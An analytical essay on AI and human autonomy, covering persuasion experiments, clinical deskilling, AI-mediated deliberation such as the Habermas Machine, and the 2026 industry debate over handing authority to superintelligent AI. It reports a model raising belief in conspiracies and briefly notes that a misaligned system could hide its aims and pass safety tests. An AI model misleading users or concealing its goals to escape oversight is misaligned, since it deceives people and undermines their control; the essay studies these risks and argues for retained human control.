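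People may come to trust an AI system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

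Fairly simple measures reduced these effects. When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the damage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before they began. This weakened its influence on every issue, while a label saying only that it was AI did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning that AI can persuade also gave some protection, in a sample of 3,208 people. A company that wants to influence people secretly will not volunteer such a warning, so it would have to come from someone else, such as a school or regulator.

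### When a skill fades

People can also lose an ability by letting AI do the work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that four centres introduced AI to help spot these growths, while doctors still did some examinations without it. In those unassisted examinations, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

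The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advising caution about attributing the decline to AI alone. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in this way. It is also unclear how much AI helps them. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials suggested AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

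Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors did not necessarily become less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. Likewise, a doctor who misses more adenomas is worse at part of the job, and patients may suffer, but the doctor still decides how to live.

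Weighing evidence, noticing flattery and working out how one feels about a quarrel are different, because people use these skills to form their values and to check what others tell them. The Polish study is weak evidence that these skills would fade too, since spotting a growth on a screen is a much narrower task.

### Is it a catastrophe to give up choice for comfort?

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose those skills and counts this as an existential risk. Krook imagines an AGI that always acts in humanity's best interests, so the danger doesn't depend on hostile AI or on institutions that stop serving people. As the AGI gets better at choosing people's jobs, partners and meals, those who decide for themselves get worse results, and doing so comes to look irrational. People stop practising, and institutions built around the machine's faster decisions begin to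 resist human ones. Krook compares the outcome to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot manage their own.

Krook argues that no amount of comfort could make up for losing control of one's life to AGI. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter compensated them for their lost freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook considers people who would let AGI run their lives in exchange for ease to be "happy slaves" too.

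This comparison is weaker than it looks. Slaveholders used force, and Douglass's point was that the people they enslaved were miserable. His testimony doesn't settle how to judge someone who is truly content and can leave at any time. Krook adds that nobody can be truly happy without freedom, but a contented user of AI would dispute that.

There is also a tension in Krook's argument. If no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, then people have an excellent reason to keep making their own decisions, even when AI would make better ones. The fear must therefore be that people will give up autonomy without noticing, or that they will have no practical alternative. Both are plausible. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a surgeon who overrules the AI, whatever the surgeon thinks about autonomy.

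Deferring to better advice is also a normal part of life, as when patients follow their doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself. On Frankfurt and Dworkin's view, a person who has thought about it and prefers to leave meals, savings and holidays to an assistant is exercising autonomy, and may gain time for things they care about more. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows he will choose badly when he hears the Sirens, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, giving up his choices for a short time to get what he wants.

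Odysseus also knows that his crew will untie him. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can freely sell themselves into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that gives others a reason to respect the choice. Deferring to AI is different as long as the person can stop. But to stop, people must notice that something is wrong and trust their own judgement over the assistant's, and they may get worse at both while they defer. Krook's warning is therefore more convincing about people who permanently hand over nearly all their decisions than about those who take advice on particular matters.

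### A man who never writes a difficult message himself

Tom has an AI write every difficult message, such as the apology to his sister, the request for a pay rise and the text that ends a relationship. He describes what happened, asks what to say and sends the answer. His messages work, and he falls out with people less often than before. In Chin and colleagues' sense, he has gained control of a goal he cares about, staying on good terms with people, provided he set that goal himself and didn't get it from the AI.

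For Frankfurt and Dworkin, Tom's messages are his own if he reads each draft before sending it, removes what isn't true and would stop using an assistant that misrepresented him, even though he did not choose the words. People have long used words supplied by friends, lawyers and greetings cards. With an assistant, someone who freezes in an argument or writes in a second language may finally be able to say what they mean.

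But Tom may also learn from the draft what he is supposed to feel. He reads that he is "hurt but willing to move on", thinks that sounds right, and sends it. He has endorsed the feeling, but the assistant suggested it and may be as responsible for his approval as for the feeling itself. An outsider could not tell from the message which of the two cases this was, and Tom might not be able to either.

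Raz would also ask what abilities and options Tom has. He can now approach people he once avoided, which is a gain. But his sister may prefer to talk by phone, and if he can no longer apologise without a draft, he has lost a way of being close to her. Struggling to write an apology is also one way people discover what they did wrong, and Tom may skip that struggle.

Pettit would worry about the company behind the assistant, which could make its drafts a little colder or more forgiving and so affect thousands of relationships at once. Tom is exposed to this power even if the company never uses it. He would be less exposed if he could easily switch assistants or write the message himself, so keeping up a skill he rarely needs would give him some protection.

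### When does reliance become loss?

There is no agreed test for whether a choice made with an AI's help is still a person's own. One possible test is whether Tom could write the next message himself, even badly, but plenty of people cannot manage without their glasses, and nobody thinks them less autonomous for it. A better test is whether he would still approve of the habit after a month without it, because he could then compare the two. But if the assistant has changed his values, he may sincerely approve of a habit that his earlier self would have hated.

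It is also unclear who should apply such a test. Tom knows his own values best, but ratings on Claude.ai suggest that people can be pleased with conversations that mislead them. The company can detect patterns that he can't, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users occasionally. But the company may profit from his dependence. And if its assistant refused to write the apology because he should be more independent, it would be replacing his judgement with its own, which Sharma and colleagues warn against. Researchers have to infer a stranger's values from a transcript, and in this study they relied on one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models. Tom's sister might be the first to notice that he no longer sounds like himself, but she wouldn't know whether he had lost his own voice or finally found a way to say what he meant.

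## Could AI help groups of people govern themselves?

People who know what they want can still have little control over what they share. Suppose almost everyone in a town wants less traffic on the high street, and they can speak freely and vote in fair elections. But some want to ban cars and others want wider pavements, few have read the council's traffic survey, and no shopkeeper will give up the parking outside their door unless the others do too. Ten years later the traffic is the same, although nobody has prevented the residents from acting.

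Chin and colleagues accept that a group of minds can be in control if it can set and achieve goals. One example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in France in the 1930s. The members criticised every draft together, and a shared ideal of rigorous mathematics kept them united. A town has more people and no such ideal. To control its high street, it has to form an aim that enough residents accept, see what is happening (including what other residents think), and act together.

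So far, AI has mainly helped groups form aims and see what is happening. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a study of public uses of AI in 22 countries. The most widespread tools sort large numbers of comments, answer residents' questions or translate. In Cambridge, England, one tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse consultation responses. To act together, groups still depend on budgets, officials and shopkeepers who keep their word.

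The political scientist James Fishkin argues that a democratic process struggles to simultaneously include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully about the issue. A referendum includes everyone equally but does not make them study the question. A citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen randomly selected people study a question for days, leaves out nearly everybody. AI mediators are an attempt to achieve all three goals.

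### A mediator for people who never meet

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members did not speak to one another. Each wrote a private paragraph, and the machine drafted statements for the group. They privately ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, which the machine then revised. Each question took about 15 minutes.

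In 75 other groups, one extra member wrote statements to compete with the machine's. These writers had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length.

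Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Groups did not converge when members only read and rated one another's opinions, but they did in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

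Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike in an ordinary citizens' assembly, participants heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the process assumes that participants are already well informed, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it. The experiments used a language model that is now several generations old. Newer models can read far more opinions at once, but their summaries may still be unfair.

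### How the machine chooses a statement

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by simulating an election. One language model writes candidate statements, for example 32. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. The software turns these predictions into rankings and combines them using a voting rule called the Schulze method.

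Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cara, write about the high street, and the second model predicts these scores out of ten for three candidates:

| | Close it to cars every day | Close it at weekends | Keep it open and widen the pavements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Cara | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Each neighbour has a different favourite, so counting first choices gives a tie. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Cara prefer weekend closure to daily closure, and Ana and Cara prefer it to an open street. Weekend closure therefore beats each alternative two to one and becomes the group's statement, although only Cara ranks it first.

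Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Ana might write as if she disliked weekend closure even more than an open street. The open street would then beat weekend closure, weekend closure would still beat daily closure, and daily closure would still beat the open street. The Schulze method handles such cycles by comparing chains of wins, with each chain only as strong as its narrowest win. Here every win is two to one, so the three options tie and the software needs another rule to choose between them. Ana's exaggeration has therefore given daily closure a chance of winning.

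### Where an organiser could tilt the result

An organiser could influence the outcome without changing the vote count. If the first model never proposes weekend closure, nobody can choose it. If the question is "How should we close the high street to cars?", it leaves out Ben's preference for keeping the street open. The organiser also decides whom to invite.

Errors in the predictions can also change which statement wins. If the second model swapped Ben's second and third choices, daily closure would beat both alternatives, and Ben would get the statement he likes least. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such models may misread people who write in non-standard English. In the experiments, people ranked several drafts themselves before one became the group's statement, but their ranking can correct a mistake only if the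 better statement is among the drafts they see.

The choice of voting rule can also change the winner. Adding up the scores gives 20 for daily closure, 18 for weekend closure and 14 for the open street, so daily closure wins. Comparing only each statement's lowest score, to protect the least satisfied person, gives 2, 4 and 1, so weekend closure wins. DeepMind's researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. They later switched to rankings, partly because people can sway a scored vote by overstating their feelings.

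Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. This becomes harder as groups grow. A statement for a thousand people might be too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily check it against a thousand paragraphs. The researchers propose dividing the thousand into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. People could inspect every stage. However, if one person at each table holds the same unusual view, every table might drop it, and the final statement would omit something a hundred people believe.

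### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of Americans to write rules for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. Its own staff had compiled the existing list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults proposed 1,127 principles on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

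Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose two-thirds of voters are in the larger group, and 95% of that group agree with a statement but only 40% of the smaller group do. Overall, 77% of voters agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups.

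The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of the test and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and they left each model to resolve conflicts between principles.

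*Collective Constitutional AI* is unusually open about the organisers' influence. The organisers excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and set the cut-off for including statements so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution could not give the model that ability. The removal made technical sense, but the statement was a political demand, and the other participants could not keep it in by voting for it.

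*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method limits this by letting either of the two groups block a principle, but a small minority spread across both groups could not block one. Anthropic also remained free to decide how to use the result. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

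### What towns have tried

Over a month in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's proposals. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted about 4,000 ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reports that the tools identified local concerns, such as residents' wish that the area not become another Nashville.

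According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), eight volunteer groups considered the results alongside their own ideas and made recommendations. The project's organisers, rather than the residents or the AI, then condensed these into nine priorities, the first of which is to coordinate the region's branding and storytelling. Lukensmeyer says residents could trace their contributions to the final vision. But so many people sorted and combined the material that it is hard to tell how the plan would have differed without the million votes.

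After the fires of early 2025, a project in California let people comment on the recovery in their own languages but did not translate the comments, so participants could not always read what others had said. Machine translation could reduce this problem. In Camden, London, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them, selected at random, then discussed it online. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that seeing one another on video helped them build relationships, which the Habermas Machine's participants had no chance to do.

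Fort Collins, Colorado, resolved a years-long deadlock over the site of a demolished stadium without using AI. Its council asked 20 randomly selected residents to spend thirty hours deciding what to do with the land, and they proposed a mix of nature, recreation and space for community events. When an interest group put a rival plan on the ballot, the council added the residents' plan. Voters could support both, and 67% backed the residents' plan while 45% backed the rival. The vote gave people who had taken no part in the discussions a chance to reject the residents' plan, and it gave the plan more force than a report would have had.

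### Simulated citizens

Few people will spend thirty hours on a disused stadium, let alone on every decision a council makes. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on AI-mediated deliberation, since participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which language models play different types of people affected by a policy and debate it. The system then reports the reasons for each position and where they disagree.

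A representative of a real person can be useful if that person can correct or dismiss it. Nobody appointed the characters in Curto's system, so a single mother cannot correct the simulated single mother if it misrepresents her life. Such a system could still alert officials to a group they had forgotten. But officials who already have a simulated objection may see less need to ask real people, and simulated citizens cannot sue the council or vote it out. *Agora* (2026) describes a more modest use, in which people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on real people's views.

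### Who decides about AI itself?

In the constitution experiment, the public could suggest how a chatbot should behave but had no say in whether Anthropic should build it. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs also controls the agenda. They want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI, and cite human cloning as a technology that societies have chosen to hold back. If the public approved, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public alternative to the companies' research, since investors' interests will often conflict with everyone else's.

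A vote on AGI would be difficult to arrange. Companies could deny that their next model counted as AGI, and by the time everyone agreed that it did, the vote would be too late. People would probably need to vote on something more concrete, such as whether to permit a particular training run. One country's refusal also would not bind other countries, and its citizens would still live with the consequences if another country built AGI. Lazar and Pascal's strongest point is that a few companies are already making this choice for everyone. That is a good reason to want a public decision, but it does not settle who should take part in it.

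Dividing authority would avoid relying on a single vote. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a polycentric system, with several centres of power. Checks and balances would constrain people, states, enterprises and AI systems. For example, a legislature might set rules for AI, a citizens' assembly might be able to send them back, and independent auditors might test whether companies comply. No single organiser could bias the whole process. But each extra check takes time, and a company could exploit disagreements between the bodies that supervise it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy, so their proposal offers little to people who don't live in one.

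Existing efforts are much smaller. In 2026, randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, wrote 35 recommendations on how their local government should use AI. Some had initially wanted it to use no AI at all. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that council members promised to take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law.

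### Does agreement hide conflict?

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine misapplies Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the organising goal of deliberation. It also describes Oleart and Palomo Hernández's concern that such technology takes the politics out of public decisions and bypasses the organisations that normally represent people. For instance, tenants who want a rent freeze may do better with a tenants' union than with a statement their landlord can also endorse.

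Some evidence suggests that consensus tools do not erase minority views. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first group statements and 36% in the revised ones. A group statement can also record that people disagree. But the researchers measured weight by where a statement's wording fell between the two sides, which does not show whether the minority got anything it wanted. A statement about closing the street could discuss Ben's worries about deliveries at length and still recommend closing it. Opinion also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

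Even a fair agreement may have no effect. Lukensmeyer recalls that in 2010, more than 3,400 Americans in 19 cities spent a day discussing the national debt and agreed on a mixture of higher revenue and lower spending, but Congress failed to take meaningful action. Tessler and colleagues intend their machine's statements only as proposals. This limit is reasonable, because if the statements were binding, anyone who could bias the machine could make law. A public vote on the proposals, like the one in Fort Collins, would give them force without letting the organiser make the final decision.

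### Has the town governed itself?

Suppose the whole town uses an AI mediator and votes for weekend closure, and the council carries it out. The residents have formed an aim, learned what their neighbours think and acted together. They control the high street, in Chin and colleagues' sense, if they can also change the plan.

A group could endorse an AI-written statement even though few of its members have spoken to a neighbour who disagreed and none of them wrote it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said in two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. The machine may have helped them see what they had in common, or it may have found the wording they were least likely to reject. Parliaments also vote on texts that other people draft, but the Habermas Machine writes many versions and predicts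 how each participant would rank them, which a parliamentary clerk does not usually do.

The difference may matter most when the plan runs into trouble. If shops start to close, residents will have to decide whether to keep cars out at weekends. Their first agreement might make this easier, or they might need the AI again because they never learned to settle anything among themselves. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because no group met more than three times.

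## Should people hand decisions to AI that decides better?

A town that uses an AI mediator still votes on the result. It could instead let an AI system decide what happens to the high street, and if the system made better decisions than the residents, refusing to use it might seem stubborn. The same reasoning could apply to hospitals, central banks and armies. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how far people should take it.

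### Who wants a handover?

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use if statistics show the cars are safer. The article relies mainly on unnamed people who knew of discussions inside the company. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of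 many things even if they decide worse.

Amodei called the report's suggestion absurd in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. Supporters of autocracy, Amodei wrote, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei thought automating such tasks could save many lives, but might slow automation where it threatens jobs and would leave people the activities they prefer to do themselves.

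This distinction is useful, but some tasks are hard to separate from governing. Mills points out that Amodei, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding people's incomes is highly political. Building AI is another difficult case. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that Amodei did not say where the line should be.

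Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

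On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's reasoning, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity may be a reasonable guide to a model's ability, but it does not measure how many decisions people have handed to the model.

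All of these speakers had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had gone public a week before Amodei's post, and few investors or customers want a supplier with a reputation for planning to replace human government. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, which Mills describes as leading the field, and a shared limit on capability would restrict the leader most. Wang followed the warning by praising Meta's safety record. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, but Anthropic also benefits if people believe all AI companies are much the same. The statements may still be true, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to what the companies build, and all three are building systems that can do larger tasks with less supervision.

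Observers disagree about whether Amodei's disavowal of a handover to AI is sincere. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports one. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says that many people in the industry expect AI to take over the direction of society because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

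Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* also questions what Amodei means by democracy. It argues, much as Lazar and Pascal did in 2023, that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all. In September, Amodei told CBS that some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments might be the right direction but would take years to arrange.

### Burnham's line in the sand

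In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Under the compact's four guardrails, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good.

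Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute believes, though it is highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An agreement will be hard to reach. US President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

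Burnham's principle also doesn't specify which humans should keep control, or what they should control. A government could satisfy the first guardrail while an AI system made almost all its decisions, as long as officials could notice a failure and intervene. The principle therefore rules out a handover that nobody can reverse, but it doesn't settle how much people should delegate.

### When obeying helps people follow their own reasons

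Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a strong case for giving some decisions to AI. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a parent already has reason to give a sick child the correct dose of medicine, and is more likely to do so by following a pharmacist's instructions than by guessing.

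An authority's decision is also supposed to replace people's own weighing of the reasons. Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. If they obeyed the arbitrator only when they agreed with the ruling, there would be no point in having one.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each recommend treatments for the same 1,000 patients. Both are right about 750, only the AI is right about 150, only the doctor is right about 50, and neither is right about the remaining 50. If the doctor always follows the AI, 900 patients get the right treatment, compared with 800 if the doctor follows their own judgement whenever the two disagree.

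Raz would still let people reject an authority's clear mistakes, which may be small, while a large mistake may be hard to see. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a total without one is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is out by thousands can look normal until someone adds up the column again. Suppose the doctor overrules the AI only when the AI seems to have made a clear mistake. This happens with 40 patients, and the doctor is right about 30 of them and the AI about the other 10. Then 920 patients get the right treatment, more than the doctor or the AI would achieve alone.

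On this theory, authority depends on the person and the subject. A government may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist. An AI system would likewise gain authority subject by subject, over people who would act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Being more intelligent overall would not by itself give a system authority over everything.

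Raz explicitly stated a further condition in "The Problem of Authority" (2006), that following the right reasons in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would not want an authority to choose their spouse, even if it chose well, because part of the value of a marriage is that the couple chose it.

### Medicine, interest rates and war

In medicine, this condition separates decisions that often arise in the same appointment. An eighty-year-old with cancer may have to choose between a drug that offers about four more months and a last summer at home without its side effects. An AI system could decide the dose, because patients want the correct dose and gain little from working it out themselves. But whether to take the drug is a choice about how to spend the end of one's life, and even a system that could reliably predict the patient's choice would have a weak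 claim to make it for them.

Delegating interest rates passes Raz's test more easily, since few people feel that setting the rate themselves would make their lives more their own. Many countries already leave the decision to experts. The Bank of England, for example, has set rates since 1997 to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. If an AI system kept inflation closer to the target and caused less unemployment, that would be a good reason to let it replace the experts. But higher rates help savers and hurt people with large mortgages, so people have reason to want different policies. Choosing the target means deciding how much weight to give each group, and skill at forecasting does not qualify an AI system to do that.

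A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and its crew lose no important choice if a machine does it. But a country that goes to war asks its people to kill and die, so they have a strong interest in making that decision themselves or through representatives they can remove. Raz's theory is also about those who obey an authority, so an AI general that helped its own country act on its reasons very well would not thereby gain authority over the people it bombs.

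Raz's theory therefore supports a good deal of delegation, but it draws the line in a different place than Amodei does. AI could take over setting interest rates, which is part of governing, but patients should still decide whether to have treatment, which is not.

The blogger Scott Alexander would go much further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as writing that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". But humanity's direction seems a clear example of something people should decide for themselves. Alexander could answer that a truly aligned AI would know this and leave such choices to people, though they would then be choosing with its permission.

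### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to people who claim a right to rule because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks an expert's knowledge gives others a reason to listen but does not by itself oblige them to obey. In his view, authority over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are.

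Better AI would not easily end the disagreement over whether people should hand decisions to it. Although tests can show that a system forecasts inflation more accurately than economists do, they cannot show that it gives the right weight to jobs and savings, because people disagree about what that weight should be.

Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. One of his examples could also help supporters of handing decisions to AI. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger cannot escape the duty to obey by withholding consent, because withholding it would be wrong. If refusing AI's help were equally wrong, AI could have authority over people who had never agreed to it. But the flight attendant's authority is limited to one emergency, and the passenger can see why the orders make sense.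 Neither would be true of a permanent government by AI.

A further problem with Alexander's proposal is that, by Pettit's standard, an AI ruler that nobody can remove dominates people however well it treats them. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would have consented to its rule. Even if Luck is right that some domination is worth accepting, someone still has to notice the ruler's mistakes.

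In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could correct the mistake only because he formed his own view and his superiors had not removed him from the decision. However, a single case cannot show that people correct more errors than they cause, and a better system might have recognized the false alarm itself.

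Alexander would hand over power only after people had established that the AI was aligned, which nobody can currently do. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A badly aligned system with good reason to hide its aims might also pass the same tests as an aligned one.

### Could AI have a claim not to be controlled?

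These arguments assume that people may control AI as completely as they like. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. If an AI system were someone rather than something, total control over it might be wrong for the same reason. In a 2023 response to Nyholm, Vacek suggested that people should have limited but considerable control over AI.

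Nyholm's point applies only if AI systems matter in their own right. List thinks this requires the potential for conscious experience, for which there is no agreed test. If some systems passed such a test, they could have a claim to protection from cruelty without having a claim to govern, just as people protect children and animals without letting them govern.

A harder question is whether AI systems deserve a share in government, as adults who live under its laws do. Democracies usually give each person one vote. If AI systems also had equal votes, one that could make a million copies of itself overnight might win any election, so giving them the vote could mean handing government over to AI. Chin and colleagues' definition of control offers a partial solution, because it would in principle let people and AI systems each control their own affairs. The problem would return whenever both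 wanted control over the same land, energy or laws.

### Power on loan

People can transfer decisions to AI under conditions, rather than keeping every decision or giving them all away. A transfer is limited if it covers only certain decisions, revocable if people can take those decisions back, and contestable if someone affected can challenge a particular decision before a person or body with the power to change it.

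The Bank of England's power over interest rates meets some of these conditions but not all. It is limited, because the government chooses the inflation target. It is also revocable, because a 1998 law lets the Treasury direct monetary policy for up to three months in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can change that law. But a homeowner cannot appeal against a rate rise. The lack of appeal may be acceptable for a policy that has to be the same for everyone, but it would not be acceptable for a system that decided whether a person could receive a disability benefit.

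Being able to take decisions back from an AI can be very valuable. Suppose an AI system takes over monetary policy for fifty years. It has a 95% chance of doing better than people, which would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, and a 5% chance of doing worse, which would cost $50 billion a year.

| If the system does worse, people can replace it | Average benefit | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
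| After two years | $475bn | $5bn | $470bn |
| After ten years | $475bn | $25bn | $450bn |
| Never | $475bn | $125bn | $350bn |

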